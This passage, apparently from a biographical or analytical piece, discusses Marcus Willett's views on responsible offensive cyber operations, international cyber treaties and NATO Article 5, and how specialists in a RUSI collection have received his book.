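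Willett still thought existing law worked for the most serious cases, where governments could judge an operation by its real-world effects. As an example, he applied Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all, to the destruction of New York's Twin Towers in 2001. He said that hacking the towers' power generators would not have triggered the article, but using a hack to destroy the towers would have.

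By February 2022 Willett was stressing the risks of new treaties. Russia and others wanted agreements that would give governments more control over the internet within their borders, which SecurityWeek described as code for censorship and surveillance. Willett warned that if the United States used cyber operations as recklessly as its rivals, much of the world would conclude that such treaties were the only solution. This warning gave Western governments a selfish reason for restraint. It doesn't contradict what he said in 2021, since he could want new rules while opposing the Russian ones.

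### Responses to the book

The book is Willett's most recent known publication. He gave a talk on it at King's College London with Monica Kello, a lecturer in cyber security there. Independent reviews are hard to find. The praise on the publisher's page comes from promotional endorsements, some by people with links to his career. The endorsers include Peter Maurer, a former president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which Willett advised, and Lord Sedwill, a former British National Security Adviser.

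The RUSI collection is better evidence of how specialists use the book. MacColl and colleagues cite it as one of the few works on the British approach to offensive cyber, a field that American scholars dominate. Neil Ashdown, who wrote the first chapter, relies on it for the claim that trust between individuals helped overcome bureaucratic obstacles to the National Cyber Force. He also cites it on the flexibility of the British system, which he considers less formally legalistic than the American one. He treats Willett as an informed witness and does not test his argument about responsible use.

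Other contributors do question whether responsibility is a handicap, though they focus on the National Cyber Force's 2023 promise to be "precise, accountable and calibrated". Stefan Soesanto and Wiktoria Gajos argue that this commitment may prevent Britain from running effective cyber campaigns in wartime. Charl van der Walt and colleagues think the principles can make operations more effective, and that the trouble comes from applying them too narrowly, as purely technical rules. An official of the force, identified only as DW, thinks some of the principles will have to change by the 2030s, partly because of developments such as cities that run on artificial intelligence.

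The wartime objection has less force against Willett's 2021 definition than against a general call for restraint, because he would let states attack most infrastructure in a war and prepare to do so beforehand. He rules out malware that nobody can control, which a country at war already has reason to avoid, since it may spread to allies or back to the country's own networks. His definition would still slow a campaign down, because careful targeting takes time and a worm like NotPetya can reach far more computers than operators choosing them one by one.
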